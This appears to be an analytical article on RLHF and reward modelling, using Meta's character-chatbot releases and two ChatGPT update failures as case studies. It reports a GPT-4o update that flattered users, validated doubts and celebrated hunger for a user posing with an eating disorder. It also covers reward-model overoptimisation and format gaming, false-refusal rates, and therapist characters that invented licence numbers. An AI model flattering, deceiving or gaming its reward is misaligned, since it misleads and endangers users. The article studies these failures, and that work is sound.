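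The team also changed how it chose difficult prompts. A common method picks those with the lowest average reward. Because longer conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty, this method gave role-play and romantic prompts four times their normal share. The reward model learns only to rank replies to the same prompt, so its training doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. The team instead generated several replies to each prompt and favoured prompts whose replies varied widely in score.

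There is also a theoretical reason to do this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, no matter how accurate the reward model is. Small differences cause another problem in standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.05 therefore produce the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6, so differences that may be noise have as much influence as real ones.

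High variance is still an imperfect sign of a useful prompt, because it can mean that the reward model is judging erratically. Low variance can mean that every reply is equally bad, in which case the prompt needs better demonstrations, which annotators can supply by rewriting replies. Nie and colleagues report the skew that led them to change methods, but they don't report a live test of the new method.

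### Keeping style under control

Formatting and length can affect which answer people choose, so a policy may learn to change its style instead of improving its content. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes on a French government website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. Answers with more bold text, headers, lists and emojis tended to win. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, equivalent to a 54% chance instead of 50%. After they also accounted for length and vocabulary, the figure fell from 19% to 11%. They do not claim that bold text causes people to prefer an answer, since better answers may also be better organised.

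Even a slight preference can grow in training. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a strong preference for a format. Selecting the best of several answers and online DPO both exploited such preferences easily, because changing the format is usually easier than improving the answer.

Meta's team looks for these effects throughout the cycle. It compares features such as length, emoji count and stock phrases between preferred and rejected replies, and between the replies that rejection sampling keeps and those it discards. It also measures these features after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to find which stage caused a change. Before training the preference models, the team removes pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis. This reduces the bias but could also discard pairs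 in which the longer reply really was better.

In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not affect the score. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They conclude that the policy was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

Another possible explanation is that replies with emojis also use warmer or livelier wording. A reward model that favours this wording would make emojis more common even if its input contained none. Removing emojis from the policy's prompts as well would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the increase stopped, the earlier turns would be the likely cause.

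The team now cleans the conversations as well as the reward model's data. An automatic tool removes overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" from SFT data and reinforcement learning prompts and fixes inconsistent formatting. Repetitive phrases fell by 60% in live traffic.

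## Meta's character chatbots: fifteen versions measured

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta's team replaced the model behind its character chatbots roughly every three to six weeks and tested each new version on live users. Nie and colleagues publish figures for all fifteen versions, V1 to V15, so readers can check whether the versions that scored best with the reward model were also the ones people used more.

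### How the live tests work

In these week-long randomised tests, the team typically sends 10% of traffic to the new model and another 10% to the current one. Both groups use the product in the same week, so a holiday or a suddenly popular character should affect them equally.

Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which people are active, and depth is the average activity of those who are active at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in a week, one member of a group of four is active on all seven days and sends 90 messages, another is active on two days and sends 10, and the other two never open a chat. Breadth is 9 active days out of a possible 28, or 32%. Depth is 100 messages divided by the two active people, or 50.

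If a better model gets one of the inactive people to send five messages on a single day, breadth rises to 36% but depth falls to 35, even though nobody uses the product less. Depth could also rise because casual users stopped using the product. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but the people who stay active may differ between them. A rise in both measures is therefore more convincing than a rise in depth alone.

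The team reports each result as a lift, the percentage by which the new model's average exceeds the old one's. Both averages are estimates, so it calculates the margin of error with Fieller's theorem, a 1954 method for ratios. The 95% interval contains every ratio r for which

(test average − r × control average)² ≤ 1.96² × (e_test² + r² × e_control²)

where each e is the standard error of an average. With averages of 55 and 50 messages and standard errors of 0.5, the lift is 10% and the interval runs from 7.1% to 13.0%.

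### Eight releases

Before launch, the team relied mainly on side-by-side comparisons. Annotators chatted with two models at once, and after each turn the conversation continued from one of the two replies, chosen at random, so the history favoured neither model. The win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for V2 to 46.2% for V7. Each version won only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons with the one before it.

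The reward model predicted win rates of 53.6% to 57.6% for the same comparisons. For V4 it predicted 57.4%, but people preferred the new version only 50.2% of the time, which is no real improvement. The reward model overstated progress from the start, much as Anthropic's had. Nie and colleagues report no human comparisons after launch, when live tests replaced them.

The table gives the results for the eight later versions, in percent. The last two columns show how often the pointwise reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's, on prompts from user traffic and from internal chats.

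| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8, August 2024 | −0.38 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| V9, September | +1.73 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| V10, September | +2.09 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| V11, October | +4.47 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| V12, November | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
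| V13, January 2025 | +2.12 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| V14, February | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| V15, March | +0.41 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

Six of the eight models raised both breadth and depth according to Nie and colleagues' figures, although their text says seven did. V8 raised depth but lost a little breadth, and V12 raised breadth but lost depth. Four of the six (V10, V11, V13 and V14) raised both measures by more than the margin of error, and the gains in V11, V13 and V14 are far too large to be noise.

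Some of the gains came from adding pictures rather than from retraining on preferences. V9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as V9's entire gain. From V10, the model could also add pictures without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for that version's result.

The eight lifts compound to about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. These would be the total gains only if every test used the preceding version as its control and every gain lasted beyond the week it was measured. Nie and colleagues report no direct test of V15 against the launch model, and they caution that model updates don't account for all of the growth in engagement over the period.

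### V12 and the 65% ceiling

V12 looked like the best release of all by the reward model's scores on user traffic, where it beat its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts. But breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%. On internal prompts, the reward model scored V12 above its predecessor only 43.7% of the time.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation. Reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and had fitted it to the user traffic behind the reward model's training data. In response, the team now treats a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning and tries to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally at 60%.

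One failure is weak evidence for such a precise number. The interval for V12's loss of depth runs from about −5.6% to −0.2%, so it barely excludes zero, and chance could produce one such result among sixteen. It is clear that a very high win rate brought no gain, but less certain that V12 was worse than V11.

The 65% ceiling fits the other releases poorly. V11 and V14 both exceeded it on user traffic, at 66.5% and 68.1%, and had the two largest gains in breadth. Excluding V12, breadth tended to rise with the win rate across the whole range. Strictly enforcing the ceiling would have blocked two of the best models along with V12, the one bad one. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within the limits, but V14's pointwise score did not. The paper also mentions keeping win rates below 70%, which separates V12 from the other releases, but only in hindsight.

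The gap between the two win rates looks more useful. It was 27 points for V12 and 11 for V14, and no more than 6 in either direction for the others. The internal win rate is also informative by itself, since the three versions with the lowest internal rates (V12, V8 and V15) had the three smallest lifts in breadth. With only eight releases, either pattern could be a coincidence.

The second reward model, a pairwise one, gave little protection. It preferred V12 on 66.8% of user prompts, the highest figure among the four versions with published scores, so it apparently shared the pointwise model's error. Human comparisons might have caught the problem before release.

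V12 may have differed from the versions before and after it in its reward as well as in how hard the team optimised it. Nie and colleagues cite "failure of the V12 experiment" as one reason they keep predicted thumbs-ups and similar user signals out of reinforcement learning, which suggests that V12's reward may have included such signals. If so, a bad reward could explain the failure as much as too much training on a good one.

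Even a well-chosen ceiling on the win rate limits only one step. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.41 points in the Bradley-Terry formula, and three such steps add up to 1.22 points, or a 77% win rate over the version three releases back. PPO's clipping has the same limitation because it starts afresh with every batch. Protection against slow drift has to come from new comparisons between releases. A low ceiling can also hold back real progress, since a model that people truly like better should win more often.

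The number would have a better basis if Meta trained several models from one checkpoint to different win rates, say 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and tested each on live users. Simulations with a known true reward can make this comparison easily, but on a live product each model takes a week of testing on a tenth of the traffic.

### How the reward models aged

The reward models lost accuracy abruptly, not gradually as "ageing" suggests. In the batch-by-batch scores given earlier, the September 2024 model had already lost about 15 points on October's static comparisons, 25 days later, and did no worse on December's. People's taste in conversation surely changes more slowly than that. A likelier cause is that each batch has peculiarities that a reward model learns only by training on that batch.

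The replies are one possible source. The team generated some of them by having a model rewrite replies according to expert-written prompts. If rewritten replies usually won, and the rewriting prompts changed between batches, a reward model could score well on its own batch partly by recognising a style. A test set from the same week, but with other characters and annotators, would show how much of the 72.5% remains.

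Under either explanation, the policy risks being trained with an unreliable reward model between refreshes. V12 came out a week after the November batch, and Nie and colleagues do not state which reward model trained it. October's reward model was 55.7% accurate on November's static comparisons and 51% on its interactive ones. If that model trained V12, the reward signal was little better than chance on the newest replies.

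Adding data kept improving overall accuracy. On a test set drawn from all the data up to the end of December, accuracy rose over the four reward models from 65.2% to 74.6% for static comparisons and from 57.3% to 65.0% for interactive ones. Most of the gain was on the batches newly added to training, since accuracy on older batches hardly changed.

The annotation guidelines barely changed, so the team avoided a conflict between old and new labels. Suppose annotators in September preferred a reply with emojis over one without 70% of the time, and new guidelines brought this down to 30% by December. A reward model trained only on September's labels would score replies with emojis 0.85 points higher than those without, while one trained only on December's would score them 0.85 points lower. A model trained on equal amounts of both would score the two kinds of reply the same, which would not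 match annotators' preferences in either month. The team would then have to discard or redo the older labels.

Keeping guidelines constant also preserves their flaws. After V12, Nie and colleagues changed theirs to reduce emojis. If that change reached the December batch, it did no visible harm, since the December model did as well as ever on September's data. Changing the basic definition of an engaging reply would be riskier.

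Disagreement among annotators working under the same guidelines did less damage. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair performed as well as one trained on all three, so annotators could have labeled new pairs instead of labeling each pair three times.

Single labels work less well for testing. When three people split two to one, even a model that always picks the majority's choice will match a randomly drawn label only two times in three. This makes progress harder to see on split pairs, which helps explain why the gain from training showed clearly only on unanimous pairs. But unanimous pairs are easier, so the 71% accuracy on them overstates how well the reward model judges ordinary traffic.

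### Losses on benchmarks, gains in staying in character

Training for engagement weakened some of the model's other abilities. The table compares three versions with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Nie and colleagues use as their baseline.

| Benchmark | Llama 70B | V2 | V7 | V14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 68.0 | 35.4 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| MBPP, short programs | 86.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
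| GPQA, graduate-level science | 46.7 | 26.5 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 83.6 | 72.3 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 87.5 | 59.2 | 84.8 | 86.7 |

At launch, V7 was 17.5 points behind the baseline in mathematics and 19.4 behind on MBPP. V14 had recovered about half the loss in mathematics and all of the loss in general knowledge, but its MBPP score had fallen by a further 11 points, even though the training mixture included Llama 3.1 examples. Some of the early recovery may instead have come from a better base model in the later versions, because V2 dates from March 2024, before Meta released Llama 3.1.

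Whether the losses matter depends on what people ask of a character. A chatbot can play a pirate well without being able to write Python, but users do ask these chatbots factual questions, so the team tracks the benchmarks.

The paper's abstract also lists a gain in instruction following from 59.2% to 84.8%, which are the IFEval scores of V2 and V7. The Llama baseline scored 87.5%, so the improvement restored an ability the model already had, and even V14 remained slightly below the baseline.

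The improvement in staying in character is clearer. Internal users and specialists held mildly adversarial conversations with the characters, and a language model judged how often the replies broke the character's instructions, for example by taking the wrong tone or refusing an acceptable topic. The rate fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. On a broader set of conversations, it fell less, from about 27% to 16% by V15. Nie and colleagues credit the annotators, who tagged such violations and rewrote the replies while doing their main work on engagement.

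### Does the process correct itself?

Some faults that appeared in one release disappeared within a few more, but not as reliably as Nie and colleagues conclude from their fifteen versions. The share of replies that arrive as a long unbroken block of text jumped from 1.3% in V12 to 6.8% in V13, then fell to 0.9% in V14. False refusals on internal prompts rose from 17% in V4 to 29% in V5 and didn't return to 17% until V10, three and a half months later.

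Other faults persisted or came back. The last reported MBPP score was the lowest since V5. The share of replies containing a list grew from 1.2% in V8 to 13.2% in V14 and V15. False refusals on user traffic fell from 48.8% in V9 to 14.9% in V14, then rose to 20.4% in V15.

Missing figures make further cases hard to judge. The team added and dropped metrics as it went, and the appendix gives no figures for instruction violations or positive sentiment after V8. Nor can a reader confirm the spike and later drop in emoji use, supposedly the best example of self-correction. The main text describes a sharp spike around V11 and V12, followed by new guidelines and a return to moderate use. In the appendix, 15.9% of V11's replies and 16.7% of V12's contain an emoji, less than V10's 20.2%, and the series stops at V12. The chart and the appendix may use different prompts, which might explain the mismatch.

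The published figures for language matching begin only with V13, which answered in the right language 45% of the time when people wrote Hindi in Latin letters and 58% of the time when they wrote Spanish. The fault may have existed for months before then. By V15 the rates had risen to 87% and 98%, because people had noticed the fault, measured it and collected data to correct it.

That is a sound way to maintain a product, but it corrects only what the team chooses to measure. Nie and colleagues partly concede this by making the claim conditional on comprehensive monitoring.

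### Engagement and the user's interest

None of the published metrics measures whether the conversations benefited users. Training uses the reward model as a proxy for engagement, and engagement as a proxy for users' interests. The first proxy failed in V12, and the win-rate rules guard against similar failures. If engagement is a poor proxy for users' interests, those rules don't help, and a better reward model would only make the policy more effective at increasing engagement, which would be the wrong goal.

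Engagement has some merit as a measure. People use character chatbots by choice, and those who come back the next day presumably got something out of it. Conversations with a character have no correct answers to score against, so a developer who ignored users' behaviour would have to rely on the taste of a few annotators. Most users would also want several of the changes that accompanied the rise in engagement, such as fewer false refusals and less preaching.

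But people also return out of habit or loneliness, and flattery can bring them back as well as good conversation can. Breadth and depth rise in the same way in all these cases. A character that helps someone in three messages even scores lower on depth than one that takes thirty.

Nie and colleagues describe the product as "centered on entertainment, social connections and well-being" and conclude, without arguing the point at length, that a team can pursue engagement, steerability and safety together if it monitors them. They adopt Llama 3.1's safety standards. The system rejects a new character that fails any required safety rule, blocks unsafe prompts and replies during chats, and admits only models that pass automated tests and red-teaming. The paper gives false-refusal rates for every version but no rate of safety violations for any, so outsiders can't tell how often the model wasn't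 cautious enough.

A week is also a short time for judging a companion chatbot, because the novelty of a new model may not have worn off and dependence may take months to develop. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified in a case against Meta that the company commonly relied on "very short-term experiments" and could measure long-term value instead. He was discussing the algorithms that recommend posts and accounts, but a seven-day test of a chatbot has the same weakness.

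Outside tests of the chatbots found problems that engagement metrics would miss. A reporter for 404 Media tried therapist characters on AI Studio that supplied licence numbers when asked for their credentials. After the first report, asking about a "licensed therapist" produced a standard denial, even from a character with a Mafia theme. But a therapist character the reporter had built still sent a licence number, and described its extensive training when asked what qualified it to help. The fix apparently depended on particular wording. Steerability also has a drawback here, because a therapist character that invents a licence can seem better at staying in character than one that admits to being a chatbot.

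Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, tested Meta AI with teenage accounts on Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook and judged the risk unacceptable. Its testers explicitly disclosed self-harm and received no crisis resources. They also found that Meta AI kept bringing up dangerous details from its memory, such as extreme weight-loss goals. The tests covered Meta's assistant, which may not run on the same models as the characters.

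Some of the rules behind the training were at fault. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children (Hendrix, 2025, *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies*). The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the chatbots, according to Global News. It added that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal. Meta later called the language on children erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. No check for overoptimisation would have found this problem, because a model that followed the rules perfectly would still have been unsafe.

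Reuters also connected the rules with Meta's wish for more engagement. Two people told the agency that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring, according to a passage quoted by Common Dreams. Meta did not comment on this. TechSpot, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that people mainly used the chatbots for companionship, often with romantic undertones, and that Zuckerberg at first resisted limiting companion characters to older teenagers. Meta barred registered teen accounts from user-created characters after its own staff lobbied persistently for changes.

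This evidence shows that some of Meta's chatbots behaved dangerously, particularly with young people, but it doesn't show that training for engagement caused this, because nobody outside the company compared one version with another. Meta could investigate with the tests it already runs, by asking people in both groups how they are doing and following them for months instead of a week.

Outside pressure has since forced changes that engagement metrics did not prompt. In August 2025 Meta announced that it was retraining its character chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers (Engadget, *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*). In October the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer promised parents a way to switch off one-on-one chats with characters (Mosseri and Wang, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025).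 In January 2026 Meta withdrew the characters from teenagers worldwide until a new version was ready, but let them keep using its assistant (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

In August 2026, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court went further and ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots, and to prevent adults from using them to simulate such exchanges with a minor. Meta had expressed surprise that teenagers and others were not using the chatbots as intended. The judge replied that this misuse was foreseeable, and that Meta itself had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools.

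## Two ChatGPT updates with unintended effects

Meta's team did not use predicted thumbs-ups in reinforcement learning for its characters, partly because users often give a thumbs-up to flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward for ChatGPT, and the new model flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. A year later OpenAI explained why its models had come to mention goblins more often over several generations. Its accounts of the two faults also describe how it updates ChatGPT.

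### How OpenAI updates the model

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the next year released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update involves new post-training. The team fine-tunes a pretrained model on a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models, and then trains it with reinforcement learning.

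InstructGPT's reward came from a single reward model, minus a KL penalty. By 2025 OpenAI was combining several signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, and the weights are hard to set because they matter only relative to one another. Adding a signal reduces the influence of all the others even if their weights stay the same.

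An update usually contains many small changes to the training process. OpenAI tests the changes separately, combines them in one model and evaluates that model before launch.

### A reward that tipped over

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

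A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a frank answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, and the frank one scores 0.7 points higher. Three changes each cut that lead by 0.3. Any one of them alone leaves the frank answer 0.4 ahead, and at a KL weight of 0.1 the best policy would flatter about 2% of the time. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and the best policy flatters 88% of the time. The cuts add linearly, but the policy's probabilities depend exponentially on the scores, so the last change can cause most of the increase in flattery.

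OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't identify the primary signal or publish any weights. It had given a simpler cause a few days earlier in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In that post, OpenAI also says it uses thumbs data to teach its models, so what was new in April may have been using the data as a separate reward. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the data for a couple of years. Retraining the update with one change left out each time would show which change mattered most, but neither post reports such runs.

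### From Thursday to Monday

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored users' feedback and its own usage data over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the team changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), and this quickly reduced the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the team wanted to avoid causing new problems.

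About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

### What the checks found

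The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks before launch.

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of prompts for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations, mostly about malicious users, with some high-stakes topics such as suicide | No measurement of sycophancy |
| Hands-on trials by expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
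| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI evaluated the model with all the changes combined, but the evaluations included no measure that would have revealed the fault. Researchers at the company were already studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and it had just trained this model to earn better ratings. Good ratings were therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved. Han and colleagues' predictor of Love reactions at Meta had the same limit. OpenAI's other A/B measures, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, came from the same users over the same short period.

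OpenAI launched the update because its metrics were good, despite a few testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision, and Willison considers it the biggest mistake of the episode. The testers' doubts justified at least a closer look at the conversations behind them, because the testers were the only people in the process whose judgement did not depend on a prepared test set or on users' immediate reactions. Still, the decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, and if they object to most changes of tone, one more objection is weak evidence of a problem.

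### Does preference data reward agreement?

OpenAI attributes much of the problem to users' feedback. If hired labellers also reward agreement, removing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal would leave part of the cause in place.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that endorse it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those answers, where r is the reward and β the KL weight, and let m₀ be the same average over the answers that don't. Under the best policy, the share changes by

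p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / ( p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ )

When the reference model almost always gives the same verdict, p × (1 − p) is close to zero, so training is fairly unlikely to change that verdict. Otherwise, whether agreement rises or falls depends on which average is larger, and the exponential gives the highest scores most of the influence. Suppose that p is 30%, β is 0.1 and every correction scores 0.1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and 5% score 0.5. Agreement then rises from 30% to 57%, although a team that compared only average scores would have expected it to fall, because corrections average 0.1 and agreeing answers average 0.025.

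Under weak optimisation, average reward scores determine whether a model becomes more or less likely to agree with users. Shapira and colleagues trace these averages back to the labels. The direction depends only on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, through the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. A few near-unanimous rejections of agreement can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for it. For example, if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten such comparisons, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and the reward model favours correction overall. This result assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can fit them exactly.

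To test how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. A model trained with PPO agreed with users' errors more often than the SFT model it came from.

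In the same paper, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that people who judge answers to their own prompts should favour agreement more than independent labellers do, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. A thumbs-up always comes from the person who asked, whereas InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers to customers' prompts. If the conjecture holds, moving weight from hired labellers to users increases the bias towards agreement.

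In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta are more sceptical that human feedback is to blame. They examined three collections of human comparisons: Anthropic's from 2022 (HH-RLHF), votes on the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to study differences in values. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user. The figures are percentages of comparisons.

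| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | More minus less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

People leaned slightly towards agreement, often in cases where the user was right. The datasets differed most where the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A company's choice of whom to ask and how to ask them seems to matter as much as whether it asks people at all.

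Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. But they did not train any models on the data, and a weak preference in the labels can become a strong one in a trained policy, as the formula above implies. Their results also fit the earlier finding that reward models favour agreement on a minority of prompts. Neither team studied thumbs data, where a user rates a single answer without seeing another.

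Memory can also increase sycophancy. OpenAI had seen this in some cases but had no evidence that it happened broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before a prompt designed to invite undue agreement. Undue agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of some other person made little difference. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't estimate how often memory causes undue agreement in real use, but they suggest that an offline test without memory could underestimate the problem.

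### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company was checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the two words a few times asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, which did not seem alarming at the time.

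Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as all others ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5)).

Training may not explain all of that. The personality's system prompt included an instruction for "playful use of language", which encourages odd metaphors regardless of the reward, and people who pick a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the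 Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers containing either word.

That percentage measures how consistent the preference was, but not how large. The reward may also have favoured playful metaphors in general, of which goblin metaphors were one popular kind. Training the model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, would have shown how much the reward contributed.

An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues provides that kind of control for a different trait. They had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics still equated the value with agreement. The one for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". For each value, the team used GRPO to train two copies of a small Llama model, one on a rubric that emphasised the value and the other on a rubric that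 favoured its opposite.

After ten training steps, undue agreement was only 0.3 points higher with the emphasised rubrics. After 1,000 steps it was about 3 points higher, and it was higher for all 20 values. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect; with 20 values chosen at random, undue agreement was higher for some and lower for others. Still, the pattern resembles the goblins in that a reward for a pleasant trait also reinforced a side effect, which grew with longer training.

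### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins to other users. To find out why, the team tracked these mentions during training, with and without the prompt. The mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

The same proportional increase adds far fewer goblin mentions per answer outside the Nerdy personality. If 1 in 100 Nerdy answers mentioned a goblin at first and that rate tripled, the rate elsewhere would rise from about 1 in 7,800 to 3 in 7,800. Users who never chose Nerdy still received a third of all goblin mentions because they were so numerous. A plausible explanation for the similar proportional increase is that all personalities share the same parameters. If training raises the model's internal score for a word by a similar amount whatever the prompt, a rare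 word's probability grows by about the same factor everywhere.

Applying a reward in only one setting is therefore not enough to confine its effect to that setting. The team would also have to measure the trait in other settings, and perhaps penalise it there.

### When outputs become demonstrations

The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI, like Meta with Llama 3, uses earlier models' answers as demonstrations. An answer usually enters such a collection because it scored well, so traits that the reward overvalued are more common in the demonstrations than in the model's ordinary output.

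In the resulting loop, as OpenAI describes it, training rewards playful answers, some of which contain the tic. The tic then becomes more common in the answers the model generates during reinforcement learning. Some of these answers become SFT data, and the model trained on them is even more likely to produce the tic.

An extreme case shows how fast this could grow. Suppose 2% of answers mention a goblin, and a team keeps the best of four answers to each prompt as a demonstration, using a reward that always ranks answers with a goblin above those without. Then 7.8% of the demonstrations (1 − 0.98⁴) mention one. If the next model reproduces that rate and the team repeats the selection, the share rises to 28%, and a generation later to 73%. A real reward would favour goblins only slightly, so the growth would be slower.

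The KL penalty doesn't reliably stop it. In pipelines that use the SFT model as the reference, if a tic has entered the SFT data, the penalty keeps the policy close to a model that already has the tic.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of inheritance. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. A search of its SFT data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and further searching found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of these examples from that of any Nerdy reward still in use when GPT-5.5's training began, so the SFT data may be only part of the explanation.

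Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention certain creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (reproduced in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). Such an instruction hides the habit but doesn't remove it, because the model's parameters stay the same. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted the goblins back.

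### One fault could be rolled back, the other could not

The flattery came from the balance of rewards in one update. The previous version behaved acceptably, so OpenAI could undo the damage in about a day by restoring it. OpenAI had no recent version without the goblins to restore, because they appeared in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and the data for the next model. Removing them meant changing the reward and cleaning the data, and the results could appear only in a model that had not yet begun training.

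The gradual fault was harder to notice. Flattery changed so much in four days that users noticed it at once. Occasional mentions of goblins seemed charming, and a team that compares each release only with the previous one can accept a small increase each time. Meta's ceiling on win rates carried the same risk. Counting how often a trait appears and comparing that with a fixed early model would show the accumulated change, but only if someone has thought to count that trait.

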